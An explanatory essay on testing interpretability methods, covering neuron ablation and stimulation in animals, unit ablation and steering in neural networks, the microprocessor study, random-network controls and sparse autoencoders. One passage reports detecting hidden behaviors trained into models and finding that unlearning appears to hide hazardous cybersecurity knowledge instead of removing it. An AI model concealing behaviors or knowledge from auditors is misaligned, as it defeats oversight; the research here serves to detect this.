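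Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose sampling many images instead of optimizing a single one. They weight each image by how common it is in nature multiplied by e^(βa), where a is the activation and β sets how strongly to favor high activations. For the imaginary unit, β = 1 gives about 49% violins and 49% trucks, while β = 2 gives 95% violins. A researcher who tried several values of β would find both. But the method needs a generative network to produce the images, which again makes it hard to separate the unit's contribution from the generator's.

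## Switching units off and driving them

To test whether the rest of a system uses a unit's response, researchers can silence the unit and see whether performance drops, or drive it and see whether behavior changes as its preferred stimulus would predict. Finding the image that excites the unit most doesn't show whether the response is used.

Switching a unit off and driving it can give different results. Suppose two units both respond to dogs, and the next layer detects a dog when either is active. Driving either unit causes a false detection, but silencing only one has no effect when a dog is present, because the other is still active.

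### Motion signals in monkeys

More than 90% of the cells in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex, prefer a particular direction of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes tests of whether monkeys use these cells. The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots, some of which moved together while the rest jumped at random. The monkeys then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions they had seen.

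Recordings suggested that the cells were well suited to this task. Newsome and colleagues calculated how well an observer could do it by comparing one cell's spike count with that of an otherwise identical imaginary cell that preferred the opposite direction. For one cell, the observer would be right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. The monkey needed 6.1% on the same trials to be as accurate. The cell was slightly more sensitive than the monkey, but that doesn't show that the monkey relied on it.

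Damage to MT gave better evidence. A toxin that destroyed two or three square millimeters of cortex raised the percentage of dots that had to move together for a monkey to judge their direction. The percentage rose by a factor of three to eight in the affected half of the visual field and did not change in the other half. The monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes. However, MT might only have supplied a general drive to another area that made the judgment.

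Daniel Salzman, working with Britten and Newsome, tested whether the direction signals influenced the monkeys' judgments. They found clusters of cells that shared a preferred direction and, on half the trials, passed small pulses of current through the electrode while the dots were on the screen. The monkeys' judgments shifted toward the direction the stimulated cells preferred, whereas a general increase in activity would have favored neither direction.

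This refutes the claim that MT's direction signals are a by-product with no influence on the monkey's choice. But the result is about clusters of cells, and nobody counted how many cells the current excited. Such currents can also excite fibers that pass near the electrode. The experiment also can't separate a change in what the monkey saw from a change in how it decided, because the monkey could respond only by looking at one of two lights.

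### How few cells are enough

Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, drove one cell at a time in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes the training for such experiments. Animals first learned to lick when they felt pulses of current in the cortex. Once they could report small currents, the experimenters mixed in trials that stimulated only one cell.

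Driving one cell induced a response in 5% of trials on average, but the effect varied greatly between cells. It was weak for cells that were probably excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those that were probably inhibitory. Any effect is surprising for one cell among millions, and this one refutes the claim that a single cortical cell is always too weak to influence behavior. However, these rats had learned to watch for unusual activity in that part of the cortex, so the result doesn't show that rats normally rely on single cells. The stronger effect of inhibitory cells is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each cell stands for a sensation, because inhibitory cells act by reducing the activity of other cells.

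The effect depends on where the cell is. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) drove single cells in the thalamus, which relays touch signals from the whiskers to the cortex, the animals responded no more often than on trials without stimulation. This was surprising because the thalamic area has relatively few cells, so each might be expected to matter more. In the facial nucleus, which controls the whisker muscles, each spike causes a very similar twitch after a fixed delay, whereas in the motor cortex the movement a spike causes depends on the spikes around it.

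A later study of the touch cortex, *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018), found that an excitatory cell's influence on detection was related to how strongly the cell responded to whisker movement. Strong activity in one very sensitive cell could improve detection.

The effects are easier to see with more cells. Mice can learn to detect a flash of light that triggers about 300 spikes in genetically modified cells in the touch cortex, whether as one spike in each of about 300 cells or five in each of about 60. But the mice only have to notice that something happened, which doesn't require the cells' preferences to mean anything to them.

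To test the preferences, Marshel and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick when they saw stripes of one orientation and not when they saw perpendicular stripes. They then used patterned light to drive individually chosen cells in the visual cortex. Driving about 20 cells with the same preferred orientation was enough to make the mice respond as if they had seen stripes of that orientation. In mice, cells with different preferences lie side by side, so an electrode could not have driven only the cells with one preference.

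This is much more precise than the monkey experiment, but once the light drove enough of the chosen cells, many other cells with similar preferences became active too. The behavior might depend on this larger population, with the chosen cells only triggering its activity.

### Removing selective units from networks

Researchers can ablate (switch off) a single unit in an artificial network without damaging its neighbors, then restore it and test the next one. They have to choose a value at which to fix the ablated unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used zero in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage, perhaps because zero is a common value for ReLU units.

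They wanted to know whether a network depends most on its most selective units. For each unit, they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The result is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

They then ablated units in three image networks and measured how much worse each network performed on new images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

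These results refute the claim that a unit's class selectivity shows how much the network's overall performance depends on it. Morcos and colleagues went further, suggesting that highly selective units might be harmful and that studying them might be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, which can miss interpretable units. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit that responded equally to all six and to nothing else would have an obvious meaning, but its selectivity would be only 0.29.

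Removing a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points.

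For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage by chance, but with 200 test images per class, the 23-point drop on youth hostels means 46 more mistakes. The damaged classes also matched the pictures that activated the units. Removing a waterfall unit, for example, lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Some classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, but they had no evident connection with what the unit responded to.

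Zhou and colleagues therefore show that a unit can matter even if removing it barely changes overall accuracy. They also found that removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class, so selectivity helps predict what a unit is used for. However, damage limited to a few classes doesn't prove that the unit serves only those classes. Disabling one transistor in a microprocessor can stop one video game and leave another running, even though the transistor's function isn't specific to the first game.

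### Training a network to do without them

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but not whether it had to develop that way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. Training normally minimizes a measure of classification error, and they minimized

error − α × (average selectivity)

using the same selectivity index. A negative α penalizes selective units and a positive one rewards them.

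They tried this on ResNet18, a convolutional network, with images from 200 classes. Ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and it fell when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, but selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, and a strong enough reward lowered ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

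Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of them. They searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of the best combination fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity from units to combinations. In the last two, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before, so class-selective directions could have survived there without lining up with units.

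The result shows that an image network doesn't need highly class-selective units to classify well. It is compatible with the finding about the bed unit, because a network can depend on a unit that a differently trained network would manage without. It doesn't show that networks can do without interpretable units, because the penalty would have little effect on the animal unit. That unit's selectivity would already be close to 0.22, the average that Leavitt and Morcos found in their CIFAR-10 network after ordinary training.

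### Used units that look idle

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all. A unit whose removal has no effect might be idle, or other units might carry the same information.

Some training methods encourage this kind of redundancy. Dropout, for example, randomly silences units during training, so a network performs better if it keeps spare copies. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could keep just enough copies to withstand the amount of dropout used in training and still fail when it loses more units. Ablating one unit at a time would not reveal this.

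Redundancy may also explain some conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Amjad and colleagues, who also found that removing selective units one at a time did little damage but, when they removed units cumulatively, found evidence that selectivity was beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos also describe the effects of ablating Radford's sentiment unit as equivocal. This is consistent with other units carrying some of the same information, although ablation alone can't confirm that they do.

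The natural remedy is to ablate groups of units, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and about 3 × 10^17 groups of ten. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which repeatedly removes whichever unit lowers accuracy on a chosen class the most. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect. A greedy search can still miss two units that substitute perfectly for each other, because removing either one alone does no damage.

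Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Weak activations may matter little even in combination, since Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

Compensation causes a similar problem. The monkey with the small MT lesion recovered completely within a week of daily practice, so an experimenter who first tested it after a month would have concluded that the damaged tissue played no part in seeing motion. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, improved after the first week but had a permanent deficit. Other pathways had evidently taken over part of MT's function. A network's weights don't change after an ablation unless someone retrains it, but compensation can happen within a single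 run. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss.

### Steering language models with neurons

Driving a neuron in a language model is easy because the neuron's output is always a multiple of the same vector, w. Researchers can add a multiple of w to the running state whether or not the neuron is active. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal state. Steering vectors usually come from labeled examples or further training.

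In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could be used to steer it without labeled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models using the passages that activated them most, automatically written descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector contributes. The chosen neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

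They also used neurons' activations to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Detection shows only that a neuron's activation is informative, and steering shows that the model responds to the neuron's output vector. A neuron that works for both is useful for safety work, even if the model normally relies on many other neurons for the same purpose.

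The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that further training had given to some models. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So a model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that it no longer stores the answer.

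Steering can also push a model into states that it would rarely reach on its own. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model, alone in each direction and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it say it was a smallpox virus. But the pushes started at 1.25 times the typical size of the whole running state and got smaller only if the reply was incoherent, whereas a neuron's normal contribution is one of thousands in its layer. The smallpox reply shows that a large push along w can produce that answer, but it is weak evidence of what the neuron does when the model reads ordinary text.

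The strength at which a vector is added can even change which behavior appears. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered toward one task but, added together, steered toward an unrelated third. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show how often a neuron's output vector would. Still, steering a model successfully with a vector at one strength doesn't establish what that vector does at other strengths, including those the neuron normally produces.

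## Testing the methods where the answer is known

When a neuroscientist says what a cell responds to, nobody has a known answer to check the claim against. Some researchers have therefore tried the same methods on machines that engineers fully understand, or on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a method misleads people in these tests, they have less reason to trust it on a brain or a trained network.

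### A chip with Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the circuits and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used this wiring map to simulate the chip, which let them record or alter any transistor. They treated transistors as brain cells and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviors. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

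Engineers explain such a chip in levels. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves data or does arithmetic. The arithmetic circuit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead toward an explanation like this.

They first forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

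| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that any program might need, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". If Donkey Kong uses a circuit before its first frame and the other two games don't, breaking that circuit stops only Donkey Kong, even though a fourth game might also need it.

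To measure tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak like that of a textbook visual cell. Yet none of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, a transistor that switches on often while the program draws a dark background will appear tuned to dark pixels.

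They also looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently, but the number that switched on together was very different from what independence predicts. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brain recordings and often hope that it will show how cells interact. The chip produces this combination with very simple interactions, so finding it reveals little about the mechanism.

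Analyzing all the transistors together helped only a little. Jonas and Kording summarized the transistors' activity with six components, choosing that number because it gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the components with 25 known signals. Some components matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. The matches are real, but they don't explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

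The read-write signal also has a clear function and its own wire, so the chip contains single elements with simple descriptions. The experiment is stronger evidence against the methods for finding such descriptions than against their existence.

### Is the chip a fair test?

The most common objection is that a transistor is a poor analogue of a neuron. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs and noisy responses, and other cells can often make up for its loss. A transistor has three terminals and no noise, and more than half of the chip's transistors were essential to at least one game. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* grants that a neuron is arguably the closest match to a transistor, but notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. A commentator in Communications of the ACM argues that one group's failure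 with a chip doesn't mean that a whole field, with decades to develop specialized tools, will fail with the brain.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge most of these differences, but argue that many of them should make the chip *easier* to understand, because it has fewer parts and no noise, and researchers have complete access to it. This is only a partial answer, because a system can be easy to record and still be badly suited to a method designed for something else.

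The use of games is a bigger weakness. Starting up any game uses many of the processor's functions at once, and the experimenters never varied the input. In the experiments on how monkeys perceive motion, Newsome's group isolated one judgment and predicted which way stimulation would shift it. Jonas and Kording concede that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

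But better behaviors would mainly help show *where* a function is. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a fictional neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for video, but still has no idea how the card works.

### Artificial networks as a test bed

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes these networks as a better substitute for the brain than a computer chip, because their units are more like neurons than transistors are. Researchers can still record and change everything in them.

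Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, but Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis toward it. Jonas and Kording, for instance, could recognize the clock in their components only because they already had a list of signals. Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether it leads to a successful experiment, with four possible grades:

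1. The results are uninterpretable.
2. They offer some intuition but don't suggest an experiment.
3. They suggest an experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the prediction.

In Lindsay's example, a network identifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates the activity patterns that track the digit from those that track the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures.

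A confirmed prediction is weaker evidence than a known answer, since a wrong explanation can predict correctly. Someone who believes that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong will correctly predict that Pitfall still starts when they are removed. To test an explanation, researchers need an experiment for which a different explanation predicts a different result.

Later in 2022, Fakhar and Hilgetag followed up the chip study with a similar test, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They evolved a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders moderately well, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 barely changed the score, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

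The wiring explains this result. Neuron 0 represents the choice to do nothing. One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-inhibition, the network does nothing far too often. Removing the whole neuron removes both the self-inhibition and the activity it was limiting.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured each neuron's average effect when they removed it along with many different sets of other neurons. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important. Both results are correct, because the intact network can work without neuron 0 even though its function matters a great deal. A researcher who removed only one neuron at a time would have overlooked its importance.

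Lindsay has continued to argue for such tests, including in a 2023 paper with David Bau that Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* summarizes. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* reports Lindsay's call that year to merge neuroscience and the study of AI systems into one field. It also reports that Lindsay's team found highly selective units in an image network that had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. This finding is only about overall ability, and a unit can still matter a lot for just a few kinds of image, as the bed unit did.

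### Complete access without understanding

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) are more pessimistic in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Researchers can already inspect every weight and activation in a network that plays the board game Go, so more data won't help them. They still can't explain how it chooses a move except by pointing to those numbers.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short explanation exists. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Knowledge of the everyday world may be even harder to compress. No general principle would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how a network learns, which can be specified in fewer than 100 lines of code,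 and how brains learn and develop.

This is a good argument against expecting a short account of a whole network, but it is much less of a problem for descriptions of single units. An encyclopedia can't be compressed into a page either, but a reader can still look up "balloon". Shone and Dunlap steered language models with individual neurons without a short account of the rest of the model.

### One neuron, three meanings

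*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about interpreting single units in language models. BERT, an early language model from Google, adds a marker to the start of each sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 768 numbers that represent this marker after the last layer and called each one a neuron. These numbers are entries in the running state, not MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

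They collected the sentences that activated each neuron most in four sets of text. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences included ones about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

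To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random:

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest in a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely produced them, but they were no more common for neurons than for random directions. Similar sentences tend to have similar scores in any direction, as photographs of dogs do in an image network. Each set of texts also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster of sentences scores highest in each set.

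The same study found some relationships that held in all four sets of texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this should happen for one neuron-word pair in 60 in a single set of texts, and almost never in all four. It happened in all four for 1.9% of pairs. So some neurons tracked something consistent, but lists of top sentences were a bad way to find it. In 2026, critics raised a related complaint about the choice of test texts in response to newer claims about MLP neurons.

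### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests, so some places passed the test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have the same problem and a deeper one. It collects cases where methods found plausible explanations in networks with random weights. For example, maps of which pixels matter to an image network can still look sensible after its weights are randomized. Searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behavior can also succeed in random networks.

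Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest cases, so the paper also proposes comparing a trained network with many randomized copies. If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + 3) / (100 + 1), or about 0.04.

In one such test, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than classifiers that used randomized copies of BERT. Even a random network preserves some information about which words a review contains, and a word like "terrible" is strong evidence of sentiment. The comparison therefore measures what training has added, not whether BERT has any information about sentiment. Training did make a clear difference in another test, where regression models used a small language model's activations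 on place names to predict the places' locations. Predictions from the model's final layers were clearly better than those from the final layers of copies with random layers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. A language model described each direction from examples, then used the description to judge where in a text the direction was active. Often the descriptions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was clearer in small models.

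The descriptions of directions in the random networks may have been correct. Those directions tended to respond to only one or a few words, and a description such as "responds to the word 'dog'" is easy to write and check. In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a difference that an accuracy score alone doesn't measure.

### Controls for a claim about one unit

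Suppose a researcher concludes from a unit's top examples that it detects historical events. Four controls would make the claim much more convincing:

- Random directions: Apply the same procedure to random mixtures of the layer's units. If they look just as meaningful, the result gives no reason to single out this unit. The units in Bau's image networks passed a test like this when rotating the axes made most of the detectors disappear, but BERT's neurons did not.
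- Untrained networks: Repeat the search in randomized copies, and compare the best unit in each with the best unit in the trained network. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, if the trained network beats them all. Keeping the original word vectors in the copies shows what the later layers add.
- Fresh data: Test the description on texts from a different *source*. Setting aside part of the original dataset isn't enough, because "questions about songs" might have predicted neuron 221's activations perfectly well on more questions from Quora.
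- A rival description: Find inputs on which two descriptions disagree. For neuron 221, these would include historical sentences that don't begin with a date, and sentences that begin with a date but describe something like a dentist's appointment.

Searching through many units also requires a correction for chance findings. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 directions for relevance to sentiment by comparing them with artificial copies that had no connection to sentiment. Only 129 passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar treats most of the rest as noise, but a direction irrelevant to sentiment could still track something else, such as the weather.

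The result of an intervention can also fit more than one description. When either of two units is enough to produce an output, as with the pair of dog units in the previous section, switching one off doesn't rule out the description that the other alone produces it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that forcing each unit on in turn, while the input is absent, rules out both one-unit descriptions.

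## Splitting mixed units with sparse dictionaries

The best-known mixed unit in an artificial network is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues described it in 2020 and considered whether it detects some property that cats and cars share. They concluded that it responds to separate things, because images synthesized to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car parts.

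They also traced the signal from a car detector. In the next layer, it seemed to spread into units that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across these units, and that later layers could recover it. This could work if pictures seldom contain both a car and a dog. They called this kind of storage superposition, and it became the leading explanation for mixed units.

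### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in very small networks. The simplest interesting case has two units and three features. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃, the activations of the two units are x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃. A later layer can estimate s₁ with the weighted sum d₁·x, and s₂ and s₃ in the same way. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the estimates of the other two by half its own strength.

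| Active features (strength 1) | Three estimates | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, ReLU removes the disturbance completely. With two, the later layer still recovers which features are present, but at half their correct strength. With all three, the directions cancel, leaving no signal.

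The scheme therefore suits features that are rarely active. If each is independently active 1% of the time, about 1% of the inputs that activate at least one feature activate more than one. If each is active 30% of the time, 33% of those inputs do.

Recording the units one at a time would be confusing. The second unit's activation is 0.87 for feature 2, −0.87 for feature 3 and 0 for feature 1, so its positive and negative activations correspond to unrelated features. A researcher who looked along the three directions instead would find one feature on each.

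Features interfere much less in larger layers. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of the running state in Llama 3.1 8B, typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even 100 other features active at strength 1 would typically shift the estimate of any one feature by only about 0.16.

The simple ReLU networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial features did learn triangles like this one, as well as pairs of opposites, pentagons and tetrahedrons. But *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

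A unit can be mixed without superposition, a distinction the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes. If a network has two features and two units, but the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes, both units are mixed even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

Superposition also has an older, weaker meaning. In a 2025 review, Klindt and colleagues use Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. They tested this on an image network with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activations for the elephant and the ball resembled the activations for the picture of both, and this held across ten such examples. Adding the pixels of the pictures gave no such match. Splitting activations into a sum of features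 makes sense only if something like this is true, but it can be true even when a network has no more features than units.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a layer does use superposition, recovering the features means working out more strengths than there are activations. In the triangle, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same two activations, because adding the same amount to all three strengths cancels out. Among the non-negative solutions, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest total, so a penalty on total strength selects it.

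This is the problem that Olshausen and Field's sparse coding objective addresses, with activations in place of image patches. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal but is easier to run on a large scale. In the version that researchers used in 2023, training repeats four steps:

1. Take the activations x of a layer and subtract a learned constant b.
2. Compute the strengths in one pass, f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W is a matrix of learned weights and c is a list of learned constants.
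3. Reconstruct the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1.
4. Adjust W, b, c and the directions to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

Step 2 is the main difference from sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths for each input and lets overlapping patterns compete. In the triangle, that search recovers the right strengths in every case, but no single-pass encoder of this form can. The encoder would have to give feature 1 a strength of 1 for d₁ alone, d₁ + d₂, and d₁ + d₃. It can do so only if its weights are all zero and its constant is 1, and then it would also report feature 1 when only feature 2 is present.

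Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) accepted this limitation in *Towards Monosemanticity* for two reasons. They wanted to train on billions of activations, and they worried that a thorough search would be "too strong", finding features in the activations that the model itself cannot read. An encoder with one layer of weights and a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own MLP. The worry seems reasonable, but limiting the encoder also means that a feature it misses might still be there.

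### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one attention block and one MLP of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They collected 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations and trained sparse autoencoders on them to learn dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail.

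Some directions stopped responding to anything during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

They also had a rater score neurons and dictionary features, without knowing which were which, on a rubric with a maximum of 14. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The dictionary features scored much higher.

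Part of that advantage could come from the method, since a penalty on activity favors directions that respond to only a few kinds of text. Heap and colleagues later found that features from random networks can also get accurate descriptions. A better check is whether a feature has a matching effect on the model's output, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations and gets no information about how the model uses them. For example, the training objective doesn't require a feature that responds to Korean text to also make Korean words more likely. Bricken and colleagues made such effects part of their standard for a good dictionary and argued that several of their features met it.

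This was strong evidence that directions could be easier to read than neurons in one very small model, but weaker evidence about neurons in general. That model had to predict all kinds of text with a single layer of 512 neurons, while Llama 3.1 8B has almost 900 times as many neurons.

### No single list of features

Sparse autoencoders soon became standard, and researchers applied them to much larger models. Even in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most interpretability tools rely on learned features, directions in the running state, or separate models that describe activations, and that few use neurons. But the hope that a dictionary would list a model's single definitive set of features has faded.

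A sparse dictionary never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, and the error can have large effects. The LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes how researchers who trace a model's computation add this error as an extra component. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's running state with a good autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old and involved some extrapolation, but it is still a reason to read reported scores with caution, because a seemingly small rise in prediction loss can correspond to a huge reduction in training compute.

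Different dictionaries also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionaries had missed. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and many of those features split further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

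The penalty on activity helps to explain this, because it favors a single unit for a combination, as with the neighbor and her dog. Suppose a layer represents a colored shape by adding a direction for its color to a perpendicular direction for its shape. With 10 colors and 10 shapes, 20 directions can reconstruct every combination. A dictionary with 100 directions can give each combination, such as "red square", its own direction, at a lower penalty. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger one has no feature for "red". The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the number of directions in the dictionary.

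Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 directions on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and only about 30% of the features were shared. The layer's neurons, however, are the same for everyone who downloads the model. A dictionary can still be useful without being unique, but finding a feature in one dictionary isn't enough to show that the model "has" it.

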